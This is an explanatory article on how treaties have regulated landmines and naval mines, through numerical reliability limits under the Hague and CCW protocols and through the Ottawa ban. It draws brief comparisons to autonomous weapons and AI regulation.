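# Performance standards and bans for dangerous autonomous technologies: landmines, cluster munitions and AI

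## Two ways to regulate a device that acts on its own

A landmine is an explosive charge set off by a person or vehicle, days or decades after a soldier has armed it and left. Governments have tried to control landmines with two kinds of international rule. In 1996 they set numerical limits on how often a mine may fail to disarm itself, and in 1997 most of the world's states agreed to ban antipersonnel mines, which explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Governments later faced the same choice over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. They now face it over weapons that select their own targets and general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), where some people want limits tied to measured abilities and others want to ban certain systems.

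### How a mine works

An old US Army manual, *TM 5-223B*, defines a mine as "an encased charge of explosive" that soldiers bury, lay on the ground or place under water. It explodes when a mechanical, chemical or electrical fuze starts a firing chain, in which a small sensitive charge sets off a larger one, and so on up to the main charge. Something in the surroundings has to trigger the fuze. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* lists the usual triggers, including pressure, tripwires, rods that a passing vehicle tilts, and sensors for magnetic fields, sound or ground vibration.

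Target selection can be very crude. A munitions guide from James Madison University describes an antitank mine with 4.5 kilograms of TNT and a pressure fuze that contains a shear wire. If a soldier swaps the wire for a lighter one, the mine works against people. Only the strength of the wire determines whether a pedestrian can set off the mine, and the lighter wire breaks under a soldier, a farmer or a cow.

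The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, counts mines as autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a human switches it on, strikes when information from its sensors matches a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of vehicle. The weapon need not use AI. In a pressure mine, the profile is a weight. The paper lists mines alongside ships' guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The ICRC also points out that a human operator watches almost all the other systems in real time and can call off a strike, while nobody watches most mines.

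The user of any such weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, who or what will trigger it, or when. The human decision is therefore made earlier, when the weapon is activated. In the ICRC's view, a commander must judge at that point whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time that the weapon stays active. This is difficult for a gun that runs for an hour and looks impossible for a mine that may stay live for forty years. A timer that destroys the mine after some weeks is one way to reduce the problem.

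The comparison with AI is limited because a mine has one fixed behaviour and no software that changes. An engineer can test a few thousand mines from one production run and expect roughly the same failure rate in the rest, allowing for age and weather. Engineers cannot assume this of learning systems. The ICRC is particularly concerned about weapons whose functioning can change through machine learning after an attack has begun, and about "black box" systems whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain. Freezing the software addresses only the first concern, because a neural network with fixed parameters can still respond to an unfamiliar scene in a way that testing did not reveal. Developers of general AI also replace their models every few months, so test results soon go out of date.

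Mines may not remain simple devices. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, argues that AI could make antivehicle mines more lawful by reducing the risk of collateral damage. Perhaps it could, but anyone certifying such a mine would face the problem of testing AI as well as that of testing a mine.

### Three kinds of rule

A performance standard allows a technology if it meets a measured result. An emissions limit, for example, lets a factory burn any fuel and filter its smoke in any way, as long as the smoke carries no more than a set amount of pollutant. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) contrasts this with a design standard, which prescribes the equipment or the method. The article, which summarizes a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers, traces the idea of performance standards back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required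 a shipbuilder to make a ship watertight but let him decide how. Performance standards can be loose or tight. A loose one might require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, while a tight one might require it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The loose standard leaves more to the judgement of both the railway and the inspector.

A categorical ban forbids a whole class of technology, however well a given item performs. For example, international law bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently.

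A use restriction governs where, when or how somebody may use a permitted technology. For example, Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement that contains the numerical limits for mines, allows armies to use mines that lack self-destruction and self-deactivation only inside fenced, marked and monitored areas, according to the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *CCW Amended Protocol II*. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set time, and a self-deactivating mine stops working for good when an essential part, usually the battery, runs down. The same protocol bans antipersonnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find, so one treaty can combine several kinds of rule. Domestic regulators also combine rules. Coglianese and Nash cite US passenger trains, for which the government prescribes a type of crash-absorbing design and sets how much of an impact the cars must absorb.

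Legal theorists use the word "standard" in another sense. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court or an official gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what somebody did. A speed limit is a rule and "drive carefully" is a standard. A maximum failure rate and a ban are therefore both rules, and the duty in Amended Protocol II to take all feasible precautions for civilians is a standard. Rules and standards differ largely in who has to work out what the law requires, and when. A rule takes more work to write and less to follow. It also prohibits some harmless conduct and permits some that does harm. Lawmakers must therefore find the right number for a failure rate, or the right boundary for a ban, in advance.

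### What a performance standard demands

The regulator needs a measure tied to the harm, a way to test it, access to the product and a penalty large enough to deter violations. Coglianese's work is mostly about what happens when one of these is missing.

A product can pass the test in a performance standard, without any cheating, and still be dangerous. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, a 2017 essay by Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, recalls that manufacturers met the first US rule on child-resistant packaging with containers that adults could not easily open either. Some frustrated adults left their aspirin bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning that the rule was meant to reduce. The original test for air bags used a dummy the size of an average man, and bags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults.

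Manufacturers of diesel engines have cheated on emissions tests. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, compare two American scandals. In the 1990s the makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to meet the limits at the speeds and loads used in the official test. On the open road the engines switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy, and they emitted more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers settled for $83 million, at the time the largest sum the US Environmental Protection Agency had ever collected in an enforcement action. Volkswagen later did much the same for nearly seven years. Its cars passed in the laboratory but emitted more than 40 times the limit on the road, and the judgment against the company came to $14.7 billion. Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance-based rules "can only be as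 effective as the tests". The earlier settlement evidently failed to deter Volkswagen, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, advises regulators to consider large penalties wherever evasion is likely or costly. A mine cannot switch modes during an inspection, but its maker can still choose which batch is tested, in what soil and at what temperature.

Checking performance requires access to what is being measured. A monitor in a smokestack can measure emissions continuously, but nobody can measure a nuclear meltdown that way. Regulators of rare disasters therefore have to rely on models, and some people at the 2003 article's workshop thought performance standards were harder to apply in such cases. One warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company builds the model and interprets it in its own favour without quite lying. The article suggests that prescribing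 a technology may be better where the risk is high and a known technology works well.

People recommend performance standards more confidently than the evidence warrants. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked colleagues but could not find any systematic study comparing such standards with other kinds of regulation. The available evidence consists of theory and some instructive failures. Coglianese (2015) concluded from the Volkswagen case, in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, that the approach "only works when regulated firms' performance can be assured".

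That condition is harder to meet between states than within one. An environmental agency can demand records, buy a car, test it and take the manufacturer to court, but a weapons treaty often gives nobody comparable powers. The defence ministry that orders a mine also tests it and reports the result, and a foreign government that doubts the result may have no right to a sample.

### What a ban demands

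A ban eliminates most of the testing. An inspector only has to establish that an object belongs to the forbidden class, and finding one in a warehouse is enough evidence of a violation. But a ban also prohibits items that might have performed well, and its scope depends on how the class is defined.

Even for mines, which are physical objects, it can be unclear what a ban covers. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, holds that an antivehicle mine counts as an antipersonnel mine if a person can set it off unintentionally, and that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty therefore prohibits it. Some member states disagree. Human Rights Watch describes a tilt-rod fuze from the former Yugoslavia with a hole in the rod to which a soldier can tie a tripwire. The term "improvised explosive device" includes home-made rockets and remote-controlled bombs as well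 as home-made mines, and a paper by the ICRC reports confusion over which of them the treaty covers. This affects what states must clear and report.

Autonomy is harder to define than a mine. The War on the Rocks article argues that a tank or a warhead is a describable object, whereas autonomy is an ability that designers can add to almost any machine. It goes a little too far in calling the attempt to define autonomous weapons as a distinct class "a non-starter", because the ICRC's definition works for deciding whether a weapon is autonomous. But that definition includes missile-defence guns that few navies would give up, so a ban needs a second, narrower boundary inside it, and the argument is then over where to draw it.

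### Five questions for every case

Outsiders can detect breaches of a ban more easily than breaches of a performance standard. Anyone who gets into a storage site can see a stockpile of banned mines, and a mine in the ground is sometimes discovered when it injures someone. But if a standard allows one per cent of mines to fail and three per cent do, examining a single mine won't reveal the breach. Outsiders would need to obtain a large sample.

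*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese 2017) lists the burden of proof among the features that make one performance standard work quite differently from another. Either the maker must show that the product meets the limit before anybody uses it, or somebody else must show afterwards that it did not. The workshop participants described this as a question of who "owns" the uncertainty. When nobody knows how a device will perform, the side that has to prove its case usually loses.

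A limit on a weapon's failure rate controls only part of the harm, which also depends on how many of the weapons an army uses and where. If *N* mines each have a probability *p* of staying live, about *N* × *p* stay live. At one per cent, a thousand mines leave about ten live and a million leave about ten thousand. A limit on *p* does not limit *N*, and it may even encourage commanders to use more mines if they come to think of them as safe.

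A performance standard requires the user to redesign and test the device, and sometimes to give up capability. The engines designed to cheat, for example, delivered power and fuel economy that compliant engines lacked. A ban requires the user to give up the technology's whole military or commercial value, less whatever a substitute can provide. Parties tend to comply with rules that demand little of them, so good compliance is weak evidence that a rule is well designed unless one also knows how badly the parties wanted to break it.

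A numerical limit in a performance standard is open to renegotiation, because raising it from one per cent to two looks like a technical adjustment. A ban has no number to adjust, but a state can read its definition narrowly, withdraw from the treaty, or never join. How easily a party can loosen or leave either kind of rule depends largely on the institution that oversees it.

For mines, and so far for autonomous weapons, that institution has mainly been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty made up of a framework agreement and separate protocols on subjects including mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A state can accept one version of a protocol and decline the next, and a few still apply the original 1980 mine protocol instead of the amended one. The convention has 128 parties, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous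 weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026); Iran, Myanmar and North Korea are among the states outside it. The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. The disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will complains in its *CCW Report* that states have systematically used consensus as a veto. At the review conference of November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the parties settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Consensus also protects existing limits, since a proposal to relax a protocol fails if any party objects. The rule does not stop states from negotiating outside the CCW, as supporters of a full mine ban did after the CCW failed to agree on one in 1996.

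## How mines came to have a reliability standard, 1907–1996

### One hour at sea

The first treaty limits on mines applied to naval mines. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the two navies laid thousands of mines around Russia's eastern ports, and these mines damaged merchant ships during and after the war. The leading naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on unanchored mines, which drift with the current. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the summary of a workshop of lawyers at the London policy institute, describes how emerging naval powers resisted because they wanted to keep a weapon that could slow a pursuing fleet or help them blockade a port.

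Governments compromised at The Hague in 1907 on the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (Hague Convention VIII). They conceded in the preamble that it was "impossible to forbid" contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and that they could only restrict the mines' use. Article 1, as published by the U.S. State Department, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed their target.

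Article 1 sets no permitted failure rate, so read literally it requires every mine to go dead on time. The one-hour limit was generous to navies because, as Chatham House explains, it gave a warship time to escape its pursuers while limiting the danger to merchant ships. A mine drifting in front of a pursuing ship would either hit it within an hour or miss, so the limit removed little of the mines' value to navies.

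Other articles left larger gaps. Article 2 prohibited laying mines off an enemy's coast if their "sole object" was to intercept commercial shipping, so a navy could comply by having any other purpose as well. Article 3 required belligerents to do "their utmost" to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", but did not specify the limit. In Article 6, countries that did not yet own suitable mines promised to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". The most damaging gap was in Article 7, which made the convention apply only if every belligerent in a war was a party, so a single outsider on either side released all the others from their obligations.

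### What washed ashore

The *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) applied only if every belligerent was a party to it. Russia, which entered the First World War in 1914, is not among the signatories listed in the American proclamation of the convention. The convention therefore did not bind the belligerents in that war as a treaty, and strictly speaking it has not applied in any war since 1907.

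On 10 September 1914 the Earl of Camperdown complained in the House of Lords about Germany's "inhuman and diabolical practice" of sowing mines on trade routes in the open sea, according to Hansard (1914), the record of the British parliament. Lord Wimborne replied for the government that the mining was not in keeping with the spirit of the Hague convention. The convention's wording would have given him a weaker case. *Mines and Humanity*, a newspaper report of the exchange, added that Britain itself had not used mines, because it would obviously suffer most from them.

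British restraint did not last. By about March 1916, Dutch officials had counted 918 mines on their beaches. *Peril from Drifting Mines*, a wartime newspaper article, lists 484 as British, 58 as French, 175 as German and 201 as of unknown origin. It also reports a Swedish warning in 1916 that several hundred mines had come loose near Karlskrona and were drifting in the Baltic. The Flanders Marine Institute's *Naval Mines, Decorative and Deadly* describes how people on the Belgian coast used deactivated mines from the beach as ornaments.

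The Dutch count could have been a good test of the 1907 rule. Nearly all of those mines had presumably broken loose from an anchor, so under Article 1 they should have been dead. But the Dutch government was neutral and did not publish which mines were still live. New Zealand Times' *Drifting Mines* (1917) quotes a British writer, H. C. Ferraby, who had heard from "diplomatic circles" that very few of the German ones were dead. He was writing for a public at war with Germany and assumed that all 201 unidentified mines were German, so his report is weak evidence. Even a reliable count of live mines would not have shown whether a navy had broken the rule, because a live mine on a beach might have had no safety mechanism, which was a violation, or it might have had one that rusted. The convention did not specify how many such failures a law-abiding navy could have.

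The parties had promised to reopen the subject six months before the convention's first seven years ran out. The convention entered into force in January 1910, so this was due in July 1916, during the First World War. The Third Peace Conference, which might have reopened the subject earlier, never met.

By the Second World War the convention was also technically out of date. It covers contact mines, but navies now had mines that lie on the seabed and respond to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. American bombers dropped about 12,000 of these newer mines into Japanese waters in 1945. Levie (1972), in *Mine Warfare and International Law*, judged that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply demonstrated how insufficient the 1907 controls were. That is a fair verdict on the treaty's effect at the time, but its rules survived. Chatham House describes them as customary law, which binds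 all states whether or not they signed, and the convention is still the only treaty on naval mines. Live mines also still drift, and Pedrozo (2024), in *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*, mentions more than 100 that navies have reportedly found floating in the Black Sea since 2022.

### A mechanism without a number

No treaty restricted how armies used mines on land until 1980, when governments attached the original Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). American aircraft had scattered small mines over parts of South-East Asia in the previous decade, and the new protocol was strictest about mines delivered from a distance. An army could use these only in areas that contained military objectives. It also had to either record the mines' location accurately or fit each mine with "an effective neutralizing mechanism". This could be a timer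 or a remote control that destroyed or disabled the mine once it no longer served its military purpose.

The negotiators did not define "effective" or set a maximum lifetime or failure rate, and they let the army that laid the mines decide when the military purpose had ended. The text also allowed an army with good maps to leave out the mechanism. Mines that soldiers laid by hand could stay live forever, and manufacturers could make them entirely of plastic. On reliability, the 1980 text was arguably vaguer than the 1907 one, which set a one-hour limit.

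The protocol applied to wars between states and to some wars of national liberation, but most of the mines injuring civilians by 1990 came from wholly or partly internal wars, in countries such as Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia. *Report of the informal meeting on Mines other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2015), from GICHD, a demining centre in Geneva, describes many of the antivehicle mines left in Afghanistan by armies and rebels since 1979 as containing very little metal and having no device to shut them down. The people who laid them often kept no record of where they were. By September 2015 Cambodia had recorded 64,553 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war.

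In 1993 France asked for a review of the convention, and delegates met in Vienna in September 1995. They agreed to ban blinding lasers but could not agree on mines. After two more sessions in Geneva, they adopted Amended Protocol II on 3 May 1996.

### The numbers of 1996

The amended text, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), also covers internal armed conflicts. Its Technical Annex sets two limits for antipersonnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or rockets. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a back-up self-deactivation feature, so that with both mechanisms no more than one in a thousand activated mines "will function as a mine" after 120 days. The same limits apply to antipersonnel mines laid by hand outside a marked and guarded field.

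The back-up suits a mine whose fuze needs current to fire the detonator, because an empty battery disables the mine even if the timer has jammed. An old mine with a spring and a striker has no part that runs out, and a manufacturer cannot easily add one afterwards. The limit therefore favours electrically fuzed mines in practice, although it appears neutral about technology.

Suppose an army lays 1,000 mines and all of them arm. The annex allows at most 100 to have failed to self-destruct after 30 days, and at most one to still function after 120 days. If exactly 100 fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in only one of them, or 1 per cent. If the timer works better and only 10 fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in one of those 10, or 10 per cent. In symbols, if *a* is the share of mines that fail to self-destruct and *b* is the share of those in which the back-up also fails,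 the annex requires *a* ≤ 0.1 and *a* × *b* ≤ 0.001.

The rate *b* applies only to mines that have already failed once. A hard landing might damage both the timer and the circuit that drains the battery. The back-up would then do worse among the 100 failures than among mines in general, and testing healthy mines would make it look more reliable than it is.

The wording also leaves some explosives out of the count. A mine that never arms, perhaps because it landed badly, is not an "activated" mine and is counted in neither percentage. A mine with a dead battery no longer functions as a mine, so it counts as a success, although its explosive charge is still in the ground. In the example of 1,000 mines, a compliant minefield can contain 99 deactivated mines and one that still works after four months. A deminer cannot tell them apart from above and has to treat each of them as live.

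Even so, the limits would greatly reduce the danger if armies met them. One measure of exposure is the mine-day, meaning one live mine for one day. A field of 1,000 ordinary mines that nobody clears, and that do not decay, produces about 10.95 million mine-days in 30 years. A field of the same size that only just meets the limits produces at most 30,000 in the first 30 days, then 9,000 by day 120 from the 100 mines that failed to self-destruct, and about 10,800 over the remaining years from the one mine still live. The total is roughly 50,000, so an army would have to lay about 220 times as many of these mines to create the same exposure.

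That advantage depends almost entirely on the back-up. If 100 mines fail to self-destruct and the batteries disable none of them, the total rises to about 1.1 million mine-days, and the new mines are only about ten times better than the old ones.

### How many mines a test needs

The annex does not prescribe a test, so a state that wanted to check its own mines would have to work out how many to test. It could do this with elementary statistics in the simplest case, in which no mine fails.

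If each mine fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* mines in a row all work is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When this chance is very small, a perfect run would be surprising for a mine with failure rate *p*, and the tester can conclude that the true rate is lower. Engineers commonly accept a 5 per cent chance of being fooled, which they call 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

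*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

which one rounds up to a whole number.

| Failure rate to rule out | What the rate covers | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Self-destruction within 30 days | 29 |
| 1% | The back-up, if exactly 10% of mines fail to self-destruct | 299 |
| 0.1% | Mines that still function after 120 days | 2,995 |

For small *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* mines if none fail, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many. If one mine fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials to show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent, instead of about 3,000.

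A manufacturer also needs a mine much better than the limit to be reasonably sure of passing. A mine with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half of what the annex allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. At one in 10,000, the chance is only 74 per cent. A ministry that pays for both the mines and the test has an obvious motive to settle for a smaller sample.

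Testing the mechanisms separately takes fewer trials. Twenty-nine successful self-destructions and 299 successful deactivations would support failure rates below 10 per cent and below 1 per cent respectively, and multiplying these gives a combined rate below 0.1 per cent after only 328 trials. But the multiplication assumes that the mechanisms fail independently, which is doubtful for the reason above. Confidence in the combined rate is also lower, because two conclusions that each hold with 95 per cent confidence are only guaranteed to hold together with 90 per cent confidence.

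Every figure in the table is valid only if the trials are independent, every mine has the same chance of failing, and the test conditions resemble those in use. A bad batch of batteries would make some mines more likely to fail, and testing 3,000 mines from a good batch would not detect the problem. Engineers may also test new mines on a dry range, while an army may fire mines into mud or snow after they have spent 20 years in a depot. Testing more mines on the dry range would not correct for this difference.

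Another threshold in the same annex can be tested with hardly any statistics. An antipersonnel mine must produce a detector signal equivalent to that of at least 8 grammes of iron in a single lump. The manufacturer can choose the material, and an army can attach it to older mines before laying them. A tester needs only one mine, one detector and a piece of iron for comparison. A captured mine that gives no signal breaks the rule, regardless of how the rest of its batch would perform.

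Even the iron rule is open to interpretation, because it refers to "commonly-available" detection equipment. Russia declared that it understands this to mean equipment available in Russia, according to the page on the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* in a Dutch government treaty database. France, Israel and South Korea declared that the rule does not oblige them to dig up mines already in the ground.

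### Fences instead of timers

An army does not have to meet the reliability limits if it keeps its antipersonnel mines in the fenced and guarded fields that Article 5 permits. Before leaving, it must clear the mines or hand the area to the forces of another state that accept responsibility for them. This option replaces the performance standard with a restriction on use and suits countries with old minefields along a fixed border.

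The exemption is weakest when an army has to retreat. An army forced out of the area by enemy action no longer has to guard the fence or clear the mines. The protocol then obliges whoever takes the area to maintain the protection "to the maximum extent feasible", but the new occupier may have no map, and a rebel group may not care about the protocol. A timer, by contrast, would keep working after the army left.

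Some parties interpreted the conditions loosely when they joined. Russia declared that a state border can serve as part of the marking, for instance where armed intruders keep trying to cross. South Korea considers that the "cessation of active hostilities", which triggers the duty to clear mines, will come only when a peace settlement replaces the 1953 armistice.

One narrower exception allows mines that throw their fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees to stand without a fence for up to 72 hours, provided that they are right beside the unit that placed them and soldiers keep civilians away. Under another, a land-based launcher that throws mines less than 500 metres does not count as remote delivery. Its antipersonnel mines come under Article 5, so an army may use long-lived ones if it fences and guards the area where they land.

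The rules for antivehicle mines are far weaker. Remotely delivered ones need a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the text gives no percentage or number of days. The mine has to stop working only when it "no longer serves the military purpose", a phrase that survives from 1980. According to the GICHD report, hand-laid antivehicle mines have no required lifespan and don't have to be fenced. No antivehicle mine has to be detectable. Participants at the meeting that the report covers heard that armies value these mines and are reluctant to give them up. That probably explains the weaker rules better than any technical difficulty, since a battery runs down in a large mine just as it does in a small one.

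Civilians have suffered from this gap. Researchers counted 137 incidents with antivehicle mines worldwide in the first nine months of 2015, which killed 232 people and injured 259. Civilians made up 54 per cent of these casualties. In Cambodia, antivehicle mines caused more than 57 per cent of landmine casualties from 2010 to 2014, as farmers took ploughs and harvesters onto tracks nobody had used for years. The ICRC supported new rules at the 2015 meeting but had not called for a ban on antivehicle mines.

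Whether the numbers apply therefore depends on whether a mine counts as antipersonnel. The protocol defines an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode because of a person. More than a dozen parties declared that "primarily" serves only to exclude antivehicle mines that have an anti-handling device, which sets off the mine if somebody tampers with it. Critics feared that a manufacturer could use the word to exempt a mine with two purposes. Italy accepted the wording for the protocol but noted that its own parliament had enacted a far stricter definition.

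### Reports instead of inspections

No article of the protocol gives anyone the right to inspect a factory, take a sample or watch a test. The parties hold an annual conference and submit annual reports, which may describe steps to meet the technical requirements. But Article 13 requires information on "any" of a list of subjects, so a state can write about training and mine clearance instead. The parties undertake to consult each other if a dispute arises.

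Article 14 requires states to prevent and suppress violations by their own people. The only measure it describes in detail is criminal punishment for those who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol. That clause is hardly aimed at a procurement officer who accepts a batch of mines with bad timers. The United States and Israel narrowed it further by declaring that it covers only someone who intended to harm a civilian and knew, or should have known, that the act was forbidden.

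The phrase "designed and constructed so that", which resembles the "so constructed" of 1907, creates another difficulty. If deminers find too many live mines, a state can reply that its engineers designed the mine for a failure rate of one in a thousand and that the soil was unusually wet. A foreign government would find it hard to prove otherwise, because the annex does not specify a sample size, a temperature or an age for the mines.

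The protocol requires some of the information needed for an independent check. Mines made after it took effect must carry the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. An army that delivers mines remotely must record how many it used, their type, where and when it used them, and how long their timers were set to run. After the fighting it must generally share this information with the other side and the United Nations. If the record lists 1,000 mines and a clearance team finds 40 still live after four months, the mines have clearly breached the standard. But the protocol assigns nobody to make this comparison, and an army may withhold its records from an enemy while either still occupies the other's territory.

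### Who wanted the numbers

The United States pressed hardest for the technical limits. The mines that its aircraft and artillery scattered already had timers that ran for hours or days and batteries that died within about four months, so it could accept the standard with little change. The exemption for guarded fields covered the long-lived mines that American forces had in Korea. A mobile army also has its own reasons to prefer mines that expire. In a fast-moving battle, it may have to attack across ground it mined earlier, and its own mines then restrict its movements. The GICHD report records a discussion of this problem that followed an officer's presentation.

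Russia and China had large stocks of simpler mines that they would have had to replace or modify, and they and others obtained more time to comply. On joining, a party could postpone compliance until up to nine years after the protocol took effect. It could do this with the iron requirement for mines made before 1997, and with the reliability limits for mines made before the protocol took effect. China, Pakistan and Russia postponed both requirements. Ukraine postponed only the reliability limits, and Belarus postponed only the reliability limits for hand-laid mines.

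The deferral was stricter than Article 6 of the 1907 convention, which set no deadline beyond "as soon as possible". A state that postponed the reliability limits still had to fit its remotely delivered antipersonnel mines with one of the two mechanisms, and its hand-laid ones, outside guarded fields, with self-deactivation. It also could not export mines that it was using only because of the deferral. The protocol entered into force on 3 December 1998, so the nine-year deferral period ended on 3 December 2007. Russia joined only in March 2005 and on this reading had less than three years left, although a government that counted from the date the protocol began to bind it could have claimed until 2014.

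The ICRC had called for a complete ban on antipersonnel mines in 1994 and considered the new limits badly inadequate. It objected that the rules allowed the continued use of an indiscriminate weapon and implicitly promoted newer models. A mine with a 30-day timer injures whoever steps on it during those 30 days, however reliable the timer is. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines warned that commanders would scatter more mines if they believed them to be safe. It also doubted that poor armies and rebel groups, which could buy a simple mine for a few dollars, would pay for electronics.

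The argument about quantity is weak if the mines meet the limits, because an army would have to use hundreds of times as many to undo the long-term benefit. It is much stronger if the back-up often fails. Supporters and critics were therefore arguing partly about a failure rate that only the manufacturers and defence ministries could measure. The objections about the first 30 days and about armies that would never buy the new mines do not depend on any measurement.

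When Hungary joined the protocol in January 1998, it declined the nine-year deferral and promised to apply the technical rules even before they took effect. In the same declaration it called for a total ban, committed to destroying its entire stock of antipersonnel mines by the end of 2000, and offered to store the mines not yet destroyed in one place so that international monitors could inspect them.

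## Why most states chose a ban instead, 1996–1999

### A negotiation without a veto

Some governments began looking for a route to a ban outside the CCW before its member states had agreed on the 1996 limits. Kirkey, in *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*, dates the first discussions to 19 January 1996, when eight countries, including Canada, Austria, Norway and Mexico, met the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. By the time the CCW review conference closed on 3 May, more than 40 states favoured a total ban, but any of the others could block one within the CCW. Canada therefore announced a meeting for states that wanted a ban.

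At the end of a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked governments to come back before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) says that this surprised the delegates, and that only about 50 governments then publicly supported a complete ban. Austria sent out a draft within weeks, and governments discussed it in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels during the first half of 1997. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa.

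The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Only states that had endorsed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban could vote, and 97 of the 156 states at the Brussels meeting had done so. A two-thirds majority would decide if the delegates could not reach consensus, but they never voted, according to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997). The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, and his colleagues judged what most delegations wanted and wrote the text accordingly.

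The voting rule still mattered, because a state that wanted an exception at Oslo needed about 60 of the 90 full participants on its side.

This procedure also made it easier for the main producers to stay away. China, Russia and India were not full participants. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines*, the countries that planned not to sign had more than half of the world's population. The United States had wanted to hold the talks in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that included most of these countries. But the Conference also works by consensus, and even its supporters expected it to start with limits on trade at most.

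### Should a mine with a timer be exempt?

One possible compromise was to ban long-lived antipersonnel mines and allow those that destroyed themselves. The United States adopted a version of this as national policy in May 1996. It would give up its long-lived mines by 1999, apart from more than a million for the defence of South Korea, and keep self-destructing ones until it had an alternative or the world agreed on a ban. Pearce (1996), in *South Africa refuses to support landmine ban*, reported that South Africa's delegation also defended self-destructing mines at the CCW in April 1996, less than a year and a half before Selebi chaired the talks in Oslo.

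Supporters of an exemption argued that self-destructing mines did not cause the humanitarian problem. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (1997), American ones blew up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Any that failed would be inert within 90 days, with a reliability above 99.99 per cent. The army had tested 32,000 antipersonnel mines, and only one had missed its self-destruct time, by an hour. If the tests resembled battlefield use, this was very good evidence of reliability. Even if the late mine counts as a failure, the results rule out a true failure rate above about 0.015 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, compared with the 10 per cent that the 1996 protocol allows.

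The mines also had military value because they slowed attackers and gave defenders warning. The army estimated that they could halve American casualties in certain scenarios, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why A Global Ban On Land Mines Won't Work*, an advocacy paper from a conservative think tank.

The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) challenged the test figures. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on demining, wrote most of the study. He explained that manufacturers calculated failure rates from the design reliability of the components. In war, a pilot may release the mines at the wrong height or speed, or somebody may set the fuze wrongly. An American clearance contractor in Kuwait reported about 1,700 mines from the 1991 Gulf War that had not destroyed themselves on time. That count alone does not give a failure rate, but it is incompatible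 with one failure in 32,000, because the coalition would have had to drop about 54 million mines to leave 1,700 failures.

The study put the reliability needed to protect civilians at 99.6 per cent, the level it said humanitarian clearance teams achieve. Mines that met both of the 1996 limits would pass, since at most one in a thousand would still work after 120 days. Blagden accepted that a timer backed by a battery could make a very high percentage of mines inert if factories controlled quality strictly and soldiers laid the mines correctly. But no government had proposed a way to enforce the quality control, and he thought soldiers in combat would often skip the more delicate procedures.

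Mines that no longer worked would still have to be cleared and could keep people off the land. Human Rights Watch, in *Self-Destructing Mines Still Pose Significant Risks for Civilians* (2004), conceded that a mine with a timer may be safer than one that lasts for decades, but expected clearance to take just as long. It cited an estimate that about 10 per cent of scattered mines never arm. If an aircraft drops 1,000 mines, 100 may lie unarmed on the ground, and another 90 may arm but fail to self-destruct. Very few of these 190 would still be dangerous after four months, but a farmer who saw them would probably stay away because of the risk that a battery still worked.

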